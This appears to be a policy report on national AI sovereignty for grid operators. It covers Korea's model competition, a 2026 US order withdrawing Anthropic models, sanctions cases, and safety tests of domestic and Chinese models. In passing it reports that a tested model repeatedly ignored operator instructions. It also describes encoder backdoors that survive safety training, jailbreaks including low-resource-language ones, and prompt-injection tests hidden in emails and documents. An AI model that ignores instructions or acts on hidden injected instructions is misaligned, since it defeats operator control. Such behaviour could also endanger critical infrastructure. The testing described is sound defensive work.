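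Naver Cloud, part of one of the country's largest internet companies, ran into trouble because its model used a vision encoder from Qwen, the open-weight family of the Chinese company Alibaba. An encoder turns an image or sound into numbers that the rest of the model can process. Naver argued that it had its own encoder and that the Qwen component played only a minor part, Asia Business Daily reports.

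The ministry disqualified Naver in January 2026, even though the encoders were licensed for free use. According to The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race* (2026), the ministry's rules allowed a team to use open-source tools but required it to start with fresh weights and train them itself on data it had obtained independently. Naver accepted the decision and did not try to rejoin.

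Security is a reasonable argument for this rule, although the ministry presented it mainly as a test of originality and control. A foreign encoder could contain a backdoor that responds to a particular image, and the Korean company would have no record of how the developer trained the encoder. Further training might not remove the backdoor. Microsoft notes that several kinds of safety training failed to remove one in earlier experiments by Anthropic. Indian officials would face the same question about retrained foreign models.

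Training a model from scratch also makes it harder to inspect. Khilar's method compares a model with a trusted original, which a model trained from scratch doesn't have. Inspectors could still use the method of Haselhorst and colleagues, which can work with a trusted model from another family. If a Korean company instead openly adapted a published foreign model, inspectors could compare the two versions to see what the company had changed, but they would still have to consider whether the original contained a backdoor.

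Another team, Upstage, faced a more serious accusation, of deriving its whole model from one by the Chinese developer Zhipu. On 2 January it showed its training logs and saved versions of the model at a public meeting in Seoul, according to KoreaTechDesk. Digital Today reports that the accuser apologised. Outsiders could not have settled the dispute as convincingly by questioning the model, because two independently trained models can give similar answers.

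As part of the official evaluation, ten outside experts also read the teams' technical reports and training logs, which let them see some of what developers normally keep private. The teams opened these records because the competition required it and they wanted to stay in. Their nationality cannot explain the decision, since all five teams were already Korean.

The second round, in August, reduced the field to teams led by LG AI Research, SK Telecom and Upstage. It eliminated Motif, a newcomer, even though Motif's model scored 47 on a widely used index of AI performance, compared with 37 for Upstage, 35 for SK Telecom and 31 for LG (Lee, 2026, *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination*). Benchmarks counted for 40 of the 100 points, expert reviews for 35 and user evaluations for 25. The ministry rated Motif lower on usability and praised LG's model for reliability and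 risk management (Lee, 2026, *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut*).

Herald Economy's *‘국가대표 AI’ LG·SK텔레콤·업스테이지 ‘통과’…모티프 ‘탈락’* (2026) reports that the ministry plans to choose two finalists at the end of 2026. In August the ministry had not yet decided how to score the third round. It could ask its experts to search the training data for signs of poisoning and scan the weights for backdoors, but the criteria reported for the first two rounds included neither check.

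## Who can withdraw or change a model in service

An operator can suddenly lose access to a model, even one it has inspected thoroughly. In June 2026, all customers of Anthropic's two newest models, including American customers, lost access because the US government did not want foreigners to use the models.

### The June 2026 order

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that both run on the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small number of approved organisations could use it, for defensive security work.

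Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's main investors, then found a jailbreak that got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw. The US government learned of their report. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an order to cut off all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and its own foreign employees. It had 90 minutes to comply, according to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

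On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and agencies, as Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports. The government lifted the order on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, while Anthropic was still negotiating access to Mythos 5 for partners abroad. In exchange, Anthropic promised to find and deal with security problems itself, tell the government about malicious use, and contribute to standards for later models, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*.

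The two sides disagreed about how dangerous the jailbreak was. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), David Sacks, a former White House AI czar, said that it enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic called the jailbreak narrow. It found that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. Every model it tested, even Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small models, could also produce the same exploit code.

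Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but some officials seem to have reached a similar view. Christakis (2026), in *The Anthropic episode*, cites a New York Times report that some of those involved later considered the document that prompted the alarm misleading, because GPT-5.5 had the same capabilities. If GPT-5.5 did have them, the order kept very little from attackers. Officials still had reason to hurry. A jailbreak that unlocked everything Mythos 5 could do would have been far more serious, and they may not have known at first whether this one did.

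### Why lawyers called it novel

The Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it needs a licence for a particular export. The department had often sent such letters to companies selling chips or chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security. The letter to Anthropic cited two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation on exports that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

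The department had never treated a model itself as a controlled technology, or its remote use as an export. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, it had said that using cloud software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many members thought the department lacked this power. Mayer Brown also found no precedent for using the military intelligence rule against every foreigner, whatever their country or purpose.

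Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* focuses on the word "release" in the export regulations. Releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export, but someone who sends Fable 5 a question receives an answer, not the weights. The government could reply that a rival might collect enough answers to train a similar model, a technique called distillation. The essay points out that the same regulations exempt compiled software, even though a determined engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it.

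No court has settled the matter. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with staff in Canada, sued on 23 June but dropped the case once access returned (Spencer Fane, *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*). In July Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's export control bureau, told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the letter and had not needed to. He also said companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of their models (S&P Global, 2026).

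Rozenshtein considers the weights the "cleanest fit" for export law, because they are the technology itself. A foreign grid operator that seeks more control by requesting its own copy of a closed American model is therefore asking for what the US government has the clearest power to refuse. A letter to the developer can't erase a copy that has already arrived, so an operator should get one before a dispute begins. In November 2026 the department formally abolished a general control category for weights that it had created in January 2025, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The department could presumably still restrict a particular company's weights by letter.

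### A foreign switch or a domestic one

Many Europeans took the order as proof that Washington could switch off their technology. Sandra Wachter of the University of Oxford told Fortune in *Anthropic shutdown sparks global scramble for sovereign AI* (2026) that everyone had known about the dependence on American technology but had never felt what it was like to face "the kill switch". The French AI and Digital Council's *Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) lists earlier cases, including one in October 2019 when Adobe suspended its services in Venezuela after a US executive order.

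Christakis doubts that Europe was the target. The government reportedly first asked Anthropic to withdraw the models voluntarily for all users, including Americans. Officials seem to have had no quick way to order this under US law, so they used export controls, which can only distinguish between Americans and foreigners. Others suspected that the government was continuing its feud with Anthropic over the Pentagon contract. Under either explanation, foreign customers lost the models because of a dispute that had little to do with them.

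American engineers built Fable 5, and an American company owned and ran it. An American power company that used it still lost access on the same evening as a French company, and regained it on the same day the French company did. Domestic technology therefore does not remove the risk of a government shutting it off, but it gives that power to the operator's own government. This is usually better, because that government will have to answer for a blackout and will probably listen to its own grid company. American organisations did get Mythos 5 back first. But a government that could use such an order against a domestic developer it dislikes might also harm its own utilities.

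### Nayara Energy

In late July 2025, Microsoft suspended its services to Nayara Energy, which runs India's third-biggest refinery and owns about 8 per cent of the country's refining capacity. The EU had sanctioned Nayara, which is 49.13 per cent owned by the Russian oil company Rosneft, on 18 July. After the suspension, employees lost access to their official email and to company data they needed for daily work, according to Hydrocarbon Processing's *Microsoft restores services to Russia-backed Nayara Energy* (2025).

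Outlook Business' *Microsoft Suspends Services to Russia-Backed Nayara, Firm Turns to India's Rediff* reports that Nayara argued neither Indian nor American law justified the suspension. Nayara turned to the Indian company Rediff so staff could at least communicate, and asked the Delhi High Court to intervene. Microsoft restored all services on the morning of 30 July, before the hearing. According to Rediff (2025), the court recorded that the immediate complaint was resolved and left Nayara free to return if the problem recurred. The court did not have to decide whether Microsoft had been entitled to suspend the services.

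The refinery cut its output during these weeks, but Hydrocarbon Processing attributes the cut to a shortage of fuel storage and to shipowners who wanted to end their contracts. The case shows that an energy company can lose its office systems without warning, but it is not evidence that losing a cloud service can stop a refinery.

Nayara's dispute with SAP, a German maker of business software, lasted longer and bears more directly on AI. SAP's programs were already on Nayara's machines, but SAP stopped supporting them in July 2025. Nayara asked the Delhi High Court to order SAP to provide technical experts again, along with the keys Nayara needed to install the software on new hardware (Delhi High Court order, 2025). SAP's Indian subsidiary replied that it could not provide the service without its German parent, and its lawyer said its officials could go to jail in Germany for breaking the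 sanctions. The court refused urgent relief (Bar and Bench, *Delhi High Court denies urgent relief to Nayara in suit against SAP*).

In 2026 Nayara was still complaining that it had no patches or bug fixes, which it said raised the risk of software failures and inconsistent data across its refinery, supply chain and fuel stations (Rediff's *Nayara vs SAP*). These are a litigant's claims, and no reported failure confirms them. Still, an operator that holds a model's weights could end up in the same position, with a working but aging copy and a local supplier that cannot help.

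### Which dependencies each remedy removes

| Remedy | What a foreign government could no longer do | What it could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Hosting the model at home | Cut the service by blocking a cable | Order the provider to switch the model off |
| Holding the weights | Have the developer disable or alter that copy | Stop new versions, the developer's fixes and new chips |
| Owning the provider | Reach the service through a foreign parent company | Withdraw a foreign model that the provider only rents |
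| Building the model | Withhold the next version or its fixes | Restrict the chips needed to train and run it |

Anthropic would still have had to switch off Fable 5 in June if the model had run in a data centre near Paris under the company's control. The French AI and Digital Council accepts that hosting American services in France would not by itself prevent such a shutdown, though it thinks that data centres on French soil could give France some leverage in negotiations.

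An operator is best protected against withdrawal when it holds the model's weights, because it does not depend on a foreign provider to keep the service running. The developer also cannot change the model unannounced, so the operator keeps using the version it tested. The operator still needs a licence that the developer cannot revoke at short notice. If a licence were revoked, the model would still run, but a state-owned company might be unwilling to use it unlawfully. An open-weight model with permissive terms avoids most of this problem.

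Domestic ownership protects a provider against orders to a parent company, but it may not protect against pressure from foreign countries where the provider does business. Microsoft, an American company, cut off Nayara, an Indian customer, over European sanctions, presumably because it does so much business in Europe. An Indian cloud company with many American customers could come under similar pressure from Washington. The EU's proposed assurance levels examine who owns a provider and who lends it money, but a provider may also depend on a foreign market for its sales.

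An operator that uses a domestic model can ask the developer for repairs and the next version without a foreign government's consent. The developer may still go bankrupt or lose interest, especially if it is a start-up that depends on subsidised computing. The developer will probably also need American-designed chips. Since 19 November 2026, the United States has required licences to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because it suspects companies there of diverting them. According to Morrison Foerster, companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they meet certain conditions. An American-owned data centre in Malaysia may therefore get new chips more easily than a Malaysian-owned one, so a domestic-ownership requirement could make the supply of chips less secure.

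Chip restrictions are slow to affect a system that is already running. Installed chips keep working, and an operator with spares could use the same model for years. The operator would first run short of chips when it tried to serve more users, replace failed machines or run a larger model.

Foreign providers have also begun to offer some of this protection. Outlook Business' *Microsoft Revamps Governance Model for India’s Public Sector after Nayara Dispute* reports that, after the dispute, Microsoft promised its public-sector and critical-infrastructure customers in India clearer contracts, stronger compliance checks and ways to escalate a dispute. Such terms could give customers more time, but they cannot override a binding government order. In October 2026 Microsoft also added tools that let customers run AI in disconnected environments and control their own encryption keys, according to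 *Microsoft expands sovereign cloud offerings as data control concerns grow* (Singal, 2026). A disconnected system keeps working even if a government orders its supplier to withdraw service, at least until its licence expires or its hardware fails.

### What an 18-day loss would mean in a control room

The June order lasted 18 days, or 4.9 per cent of a year. That is about 50 times the downtime allowed under a cloud service guarantee of 99.9 per cent availability, which is just under nine hours a year.

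Losing the assistant that advises dispatchers would mainly cost money. The dispatchers would return to their own methods and more often pay power stations to change their output. Germany spent about €143 million on managing congestion in an average 18 days of 2024. If the assistant normally saved a tenth of that, its absence would cost about €14 million. The grid would be no less secure, provided enough staff still knew how to do the work.

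A tool that acts on the network itself is different, because the dangerous period may be the first few minutes. If it disappears while relieving an overloaded line, something else must take over before automatic protection disconnects the line and pushes its power onto neighbouring lines. An operator that has been running the network closer to its limits because it trusts the tool must also reduce the flows quickly. Anthropic's 90 minutes of notice would be enough for that, but its customers had no such notice.

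The annual percentage does not show this difference. A tool that fails for 71 minutes every day is also unavailable for 4.9 per cent of the year. If the tool only gives advice, these failures would be a nuisance, but they would keep dispatchers in practice. If the tool acts, it would have to hand over control 365 times a year instead of once, and each handover could go wrong.

The June order probably did little harm in control rooms. Fable 5 had been on sale for three days, far too short a time for a careful operator to test and deploy it. Customers could also switch to the older Claude Opus 4.8, though Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warns that companies may have to validate a substitute or check sector rules before they use it. An operator that had already tested Opus 4.8 on its own alarms could have switched the same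 evening. One such order in 2026 is also weak evidence of how often to expect them.

### Repair from the centre

A company that can withdraw a model from all its customers can also repair it for all of them. During the 18 days, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens what users ask and what the model answers. According to Anthropic, it blocks the technique from Amazon's report in more than 99 per cent of cases. Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8. Government testers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation tried both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong. When Fable 5 returned, every customer had the new protection without installing anything.

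If thousands of operators had held their own copies, each would have had to hear about the flaw, obtain the new classifier and install it. On an air-gapped network, someone must also carry the files in and test them there. An operator that updates every three months would leave a flaw open for an average of six weeks after a fix was available, more than twice as long as the June order lasted. That assumes updates happen on schedule, and many of the computers that WannaCry hit had not been updated on schedule.

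A central provider can also see attacks that no single customer would recognise. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to study and stop jailbreaks, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). This helps security but conflicts with one of the main reasons for sovereignty requirements, because a grid operator's switching plans could be stored on a foreign company's servers for a month.

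Sometimes withdrawal is the right response. Christakis observes that a credible warning about a frontier model would also have put European authorities under pressure to act. Anthropic accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe deployments, but objected to how this order was made. If testers found that a widely used assistant sometimes proposed switching actions that could black out a city, its provider could stop it everywhere within the hour. Nobody could stop every copy that quickly if the copies ran on air-gapped networks. The developer could only warn the operators, some of whom might not read the warning.

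How much an operator gains from central repair depends on the flaw. The June jailbreak mattered because Fable 5 was open to the public, so strangers could try to misuse it. On an air-gapped network with a few dozen vetted dispatchers, hardly anyone would be able to try. But if a model misreads a type of alarm or follows instructions hidden in a supplier's manual, isolation gives little protection, and a late fix could lead to serious harm.

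The order could have delayed the repair because it barred Anthropic's foreign employees from the models. Rozenshtein warned that this might exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the problem. The letter of 26 June, two weeks after the original order, exempted Anthropic's foreign employees for Mythos 5.

Central changes can also make a model worse for a particular customer. The new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. An engineer asking for help with a script that reads relay settings might now get an answer from the older model. The service notifies users when this happens, but an operator that tested Fable 5 in early June would not have tested this behaviour. A change that reaches every customer at once could also put a telecom operator in breach of India's draft guidelines.

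A fault in a centrally run service can also affect all its customers. Federalna's *Brazilska zastupnica pozvala na jačanje digitalnog suvereniteta* (2026) reports that a failure at Microsoft in November 2026 disrupted Outlook, Teams and its AI assistant Copilot for users in several countries, some of whom still had trouble the next day. In the same month, intruders used a flaw in one of the company's cloud services to take secret credentials from European energy companies. Microsoft says it fixed the flaw, but it told customers to change their passwords themselves (Estadão's *Falha da Microsoft expõe segredos de empresas de energia da Europa*). The stolen credentials remained usable until each company did so.

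Whether the grid operator in the earlier example should hold the model's weights depends largely on how well it maintains its systems. If its engineers can test each update on recorded alarms and install it within days, it can hold the weights and keep most of the benefit of central repair. It can also refuse an update that makes the assistant worse. A utility that has left hundreds of substations without modern firewalls would probably leave its model unpatched too. If the assistant only advises, such a utility may be safer renting a service that a foreign company repairs and keeping a tested substitute ready in case the service stops.

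## How safe the available domestic models are

An operator that holds a domestic model's weights can keep it running through a dispute, but that is of little use if the model misreads alarms. It is mostly unknown whether the available domestic models are good enough. Detailed public safety tests concentrate on American and Chinese models, and a rule like the one India is reportedly considering would exclude both.

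### Few tests of Indian and European models

No government or independent laboratory appears to have published a safety evaluation of Sarvam's or BharatGen's models. *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs* (Raschka, 2026) lists two Sarvam models among the open-weight releases of early 2026, so any laboratory with enough chips could download them and try to jailbreak them. American testers have done this with several Chinese models, presumably because those models have more users and worry the US government more.

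In May 2025 the American security company Enkrypt AI reported that two Mistral models that read both images and text were 18 to 40 times more likely than leading American models to give dangerous information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials. Enkrypt sells tools that fix such problems, and Mistral has since replaced those models. The result is also of little use to EDF, which needs to know whether a Mistral model reads a reactor manual correctly.

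Without test results, a buyer can at least look for a published safety framework, in which a developer states which dangerous abilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. The research group METR counted twelve companies with such frameworks in 2025. Nine were American, and the others were Naver of South Korea, G42 of the United Arab Emirates and Cohere of Canada. Mistral was not on the list, though that year it signed the EU's code of practice, which commits developers of the most powerful models to write a safety framework. The practice is also rare in China. *Дешевле, злее и без соплей* (Antipov, 2026), an article on Chinese developers, reports that only nine of 857 releases came with a public risk assessment before launch.

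Naver's framework calls for evaluating its most capable models every three months, or sooner if their abilities jump. Naver was the only one of the five original teams on METR's list, and the Korean ministry disqualified it over its Chinese encoder. A framework is only a commitment, and Naver's rivals may test just as carefully in private, but the ministry gave up some public evidence of safety to keep the program more fully domestic.

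### The capability gap

The best-measured gap is between closed models and the leading open-weight ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days since a closed model first reached each open-weight model's score. On 3 December, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. The gap is wider for hacking skills alone. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) finds that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, scores as well as the best closed models did six to seven months earlier. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* dates that finding to October 2026 and gives an average lag of four months for general ability, from an analysis in May.

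How far open models appear to lag depends heavily on whether developers could have seen the test questions. *How far behind are open models?*, which draws on 17 benchmarks, puts the lag at four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten months on private ones. Developers may tune a model to a public test, or the test's questions may end up in the training data. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, found the same pattern in its July 2026 *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*. GLM-5.2 matched the American models on well-known science questions but fell far behind on CAISI's private programming test.

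| Test | Questions | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | Public | 91.4% | 90.9% | 95.5% |
| Fixing faults in real software (SWE-Bench Verified) | Public | 75.3% | 87.1% | 81.0% |
| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench) | Private | 41.7% | 60.7% | 78.0% |

A grid operator's alarms are also like a private test, because no developer has practised on them, so the operator should expect a gap closer to the one in the bottom row than the one in the top row. It should expect an even larger gap with most national models, since these figures describe the leading open-weight models. Even the Indian official who praised the country's models put them at "up to 80 per cent" of the frontier.

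A less capable model will usually make more mistakes, but an attacker can also do less damage with it. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated attack on a fairly well-defended network. With their cyber safeguards off, both Astra models broke in on every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. An intruder who took over a control-room assistant would gain much more from a model with the Astra models' hacking abilities, which would be of no use to the dispatchers.

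Some developers deliberately limit their models' capabilities. Moonshot removed hacking material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro while keeping the model's general coding skills, according to ChinaTechNews' *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026). A buyer comparing models by cyber scores would rank Kimi lower for this, but it is an advantage for most utilities.

### What testers found in Chinese models

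Even governments that want domestic AI may end up using a Chinese open-weight model as a stopgap or as the base of a national model.

CAISI published its newest assessment, of GLM-5.3, on 17 September. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that CAISI called it the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far. In their own tests at Anthropic, the researchers used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64 to 100 per cent of the time. The same techniques failed against Claude models with safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, GLM-5.3's developer, so its comparison needs outside confirmation.

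Japan's AI safety institute tested GLM-5.3 in October and found its ability to write attack code more than double its predecessor's (日本時事新聞, *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価*, 2026). The security firm Irregular ran the model through 13 simulated multi-stage attacks. It completed three at least once, and in separate tests it repeatedly ignored instructions (AsiaOne, *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*, 2026). The ignored instructions should worry a control room more than the attacks. An operator may tell an agent to read the switching system but never write to it, and unless the software also blocks writing, the operator is relying on the agent to obey.

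Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3 turned Firefox security fixes into working attacks, for about $1,000 each, before users had received the update. A utility that is slow to patch its software faces this threat even if it buys a different model.

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes two tests that CAISI and its British counterpart ran in July on Kimi K3, an earlier Moonshot model. The first gave the model 41 known flaws in the software that runs web code in the Chrome browser and asked it to build attacks. Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target, while the best models did so for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. The second used a simulated company network of about 20 machines, with a 32-step route through it that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and finished once in ten attempts, while the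 best American models averaged 28.5 steps. A real network would be harder, because this one had no defenders and the testers had planted the route. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting either task.

CAISI's report on GLM-5.2, also from July, covers more than hacking and bears more directly on infrastructure. The testers downloaded the weights and ran them on their own servers, so the results describe what an operator would get by doing the same. The model refused most of the 30 requests that had a plainly malicious purpose, but none of the ten attack-building tasks that were not framed as malicious. The effect of framing may explain another result, reported in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. SaferAI, a non-profit, saw no refusals at all on its offensive-cyber and dual-use biology tasks. CAISI also found that GLM-5.2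 answered more of the sensitive biology questions than American models did.

CAISI also tested for hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. The testers hid instructions in emails, calendar entries and documents, using the most effective of 31 publicly known attacks. GLM-5.2 never followed them. Against attacks that a program refined by trial and error, it resisted for longer than the other open-weight models, but not as long as the American ones. This is a marked change from 2025, when CAISI found that agents built on a DeepSeek model were 12 times more likely than American ones to follow malicious instructions.

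Resistance to hijacking matters much more than refusals for the grid operator's assistant, because it will read fault reports and manuals from outside the company. A Just Security article that favours common testing standards for all models asserts that no Chinese model would "come close" to passing, but GLM-5.2 came fairly close, at least on resistance to hijacking.

### The tester's interests

CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which also promotes American technology and sent the June order on Fable 5. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that the centre has been renamed, has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. Two former officials said the White House had asked the centre's staff to report to it informally. In August, members of Congress began asking why the centre had stopped publishing reports. It did publish the September assessment,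 which covered a Chinese model.

The July reports seem mostly even-handed. CAISI reproduced two of Z.ai's own benchmark results to check its set-up, used a prompt from Z.ai that raised the maths scores, and credited GLM-5.2 with resisting hijackers. British testers shared the work on Kimi K3. But one choice in the safeguard tests favours the American side, because the closed American models ran with the filters that the public gets, while the Chinese models ran without any added filters. That comparison is right for an operator that downloads the weights and adds nothing, but an operator that installed its own filters might find a smaller difference.

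The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) has a more openly political aim. In a November report written jointly with the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, it recommends building an American alternative to Chinese open-weight models and warns that anyone can strip the safeguards from GLM-5.3 with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. But the same weakness would affect any American or Indian model whose developer published the weights.

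### Local languages

Supporters of national models often argue that these models fail less in local languages than foreign ones do. Foreign models can indeed be less safe in those languages. In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (2023), Yong, Menghini and Bach translated 520 harmful requests into languages with little text online, such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. For 79 per cent of the requests, at least one translation got a harmful answer from GPT-4, compared with under 1 per cent in English.

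GPT-4 is long out of date, but the problem persists. In 2025 Singapore's AI safety institute led a joint exercise with partners including Japan, Kenya and France. The testers gave two open-weight models more than 6,000 translated prompts in ten languages, including Telugu, and found that the strength of the safeguards still varied with the language and the type of harm. Automated graders were not always reliable, so the testers also needed people who could read the answers.

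Neither study included an Indian model, so neither can show that one would do better in Telugu. An Indian model may well understand a Telugu fault report better because it was trained on more Telugu text. Its safeguards may be weaker, however. A developer has to train and test safeguards in each language, and a start-up that covers twelve languages may do this less thoroughly than a large foreign company that covers only the most widely spoken. The better choice also depends on which language the users work in. Suppose an Indian model interprets 92 per cent of reports correctly in both English and Tamil, while a foreign one manages 97 per cent in English and 88 per cent in Tamil. The Indian model would be the better choice for a repair crew that writes in Tamil, but not for a control room that works in English.

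### Small models for one task

Much of the AI in a power grid is not a language model, and the case for building these other models at home is stronger. A small model that does one job is usually easier to verify, because its inputs are limited and the right answer soon becomes known. An hourly demand forecast gives the operator 8,760 checks a year. If a model gets through *n* independent checks without a failure, the operator can be 95 per cent confident that its true failure rate is below about 3/*n*. A year without a serious miss would therefore put the rate below roughly 1 in 2,900. The real assurance is weaker, because neighbouring hours share the same weather, so the checks are not fully independent, and because next summer may be hotter than any in the record.

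Engineers can sometimes prove how such models will behave instead of testing them on a sample of inputs. In *Verification of Neural Network Behaviour*, Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis studied small networks that classify the state of a grid as secure or insecure. They rewrote each network as an optimisation problem, which let them either prove that it would give the same classification for every state within a certain range or find a state where it would not. They demonstrated this on test grids with up to 162 connection points. The proof covers only what the network computes, so a network trained on some mislabelled examples may be provably consistent and still wrong. Nobody can produce a comparable proof for a language model with billions of parameters.

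A model with few parameters can still be hard to verify. ZenteiQ's Dhr models fit on a phone, but they accept any text a user types, so testers face the same endless range of inputs as with a much larger model. The forecaster is easier to verify because its job is narrow.

Utilities can train such forecasters themselves, so a rule requiring domestic models would be easy for them to meet. But a forecaster cannot read a supplier's manual or explain an alarm. A narrow model could still make the general assistant safer by checking each of its proposals against the state of the grid before a dispatcher sees it. This would work whether the assistant was domestic or foreign.

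### When two models make the same mistake

Operators can also use a second general model, possibly a domestic one, as a check. The check helps less the more often the two models fail on the same inputs. If each model is wrong on a share *p* of inputs and their errors have correlation *ρ*, both are wrong on a share *p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*). If *p* is 5 per cent and the errors are independent, both models are wrong on 0.25 per cent of inputs. If the correlation is 0.5, both are wrong on about 2.6 per cent, which is more than half of the inputs that the first model gets wrong.

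Real models share errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 language models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. On a question with four options, two random wrong answers would match a third of the time. Models from the same company or with the same design had more errors in common. Larger and more accurate models also had more errors in common, even when different companies had built them.

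The 60 per cent figure measures something different from *ρ*, and an operator needs both. When two models give different wrong answers, the disagreement at least alerts the dispatcher to a problem. If both models erred on 2.6 per cent of inputs and agreed in 60 per cent of those cases, they would give the same wrong answer, with no warning to the dispatcher, on about 1.6 per cent of inputs.

Models from different countries may make some of the same mistakes. The House Homeland Security Committee says Chinese developers distilled American models on a large scale, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that this may explain Kimi K3's uneven results. A model that learned from another model's answers could well have picked up some of that model's errors, although neither source measures this.

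A domestic model could be useful alongside a foreign one even if it is weaker. If a foreign model errs on 5 per cent of inputs and an Indian one on 10 per cent, but their errors have a correlation of only 0.2 because their developers used different data, both would err on the same input about 1.8 per cent of the time. That is less often than two 5 per cent models whose errors have a correlation of 0.5. However, the operator would get more false alarms. One model would be right and the other wrong on 11 per cent of inputs instead of 5, and a dispatcher would have to settle each case. Nobody seems to have measured the correlation between Sarvam's errors and Claude's, so the Indian model's advantage is a guess.

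That benefit exists only if the operator keeps both models. A ban on foreign models would remove one of them and could leave the country with less variety. If five utilities now use models from three foreign companies and all switch to the same national one, a misread alarm that would have affected one or two of them could affect all five at once. South Korea's competition is due to end with two finalists. India is backing many more models, but only a few are candidates for technical work, and if the rules allow retrained foreign weights, two Indian products could both be retrained versions of the same Chinese model.

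## What happens to testing when each country does its own

A country that replaces foreign models with its own also needs someone to test the replacements. It can set up its own testing body, rely on another country's results, or share the work. So far only a few governments have much testing capacity, and they have used most of it on American and Chinese models.

### Who tests now

The UK AI Security Institute was set up in November 2023 and is part of the government's science and technology department. Leading developers voluntarily let it test new models before release. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that the institute has no legal power to make a company share a model.

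In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give the UK AI Security Institute new models until US agencies had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that officials wanted to secure American systems first, and that Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model. The White House dropped the request in October, according to a Telegraph story cited in *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026). The interruption lasted 17 days.

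CAISI, the American counterpart, also works through agreements with developers. In June Anthropic promised US government testers early access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security. The testers would also have access to the models' safeguards and work alongside Anthropic's technical staff.

The EU's AI Office, part of the European Commission, has stronger powers. It can demand access to a model and evaluate it, and the Commission can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The AI Act's duties for developers of advanced general models became enforceable on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission presents EU Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

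India announced its AI Safety Institute in January 2025 as a network of universities and other research bodies under the IndiaAI Mission. The same programme funds the Indian models that the institute might have to evaluate, so officials have a reason to hope for good results.

Ten testing bodies belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which began in 2024 under another name. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists the members as Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. India and China are not members.

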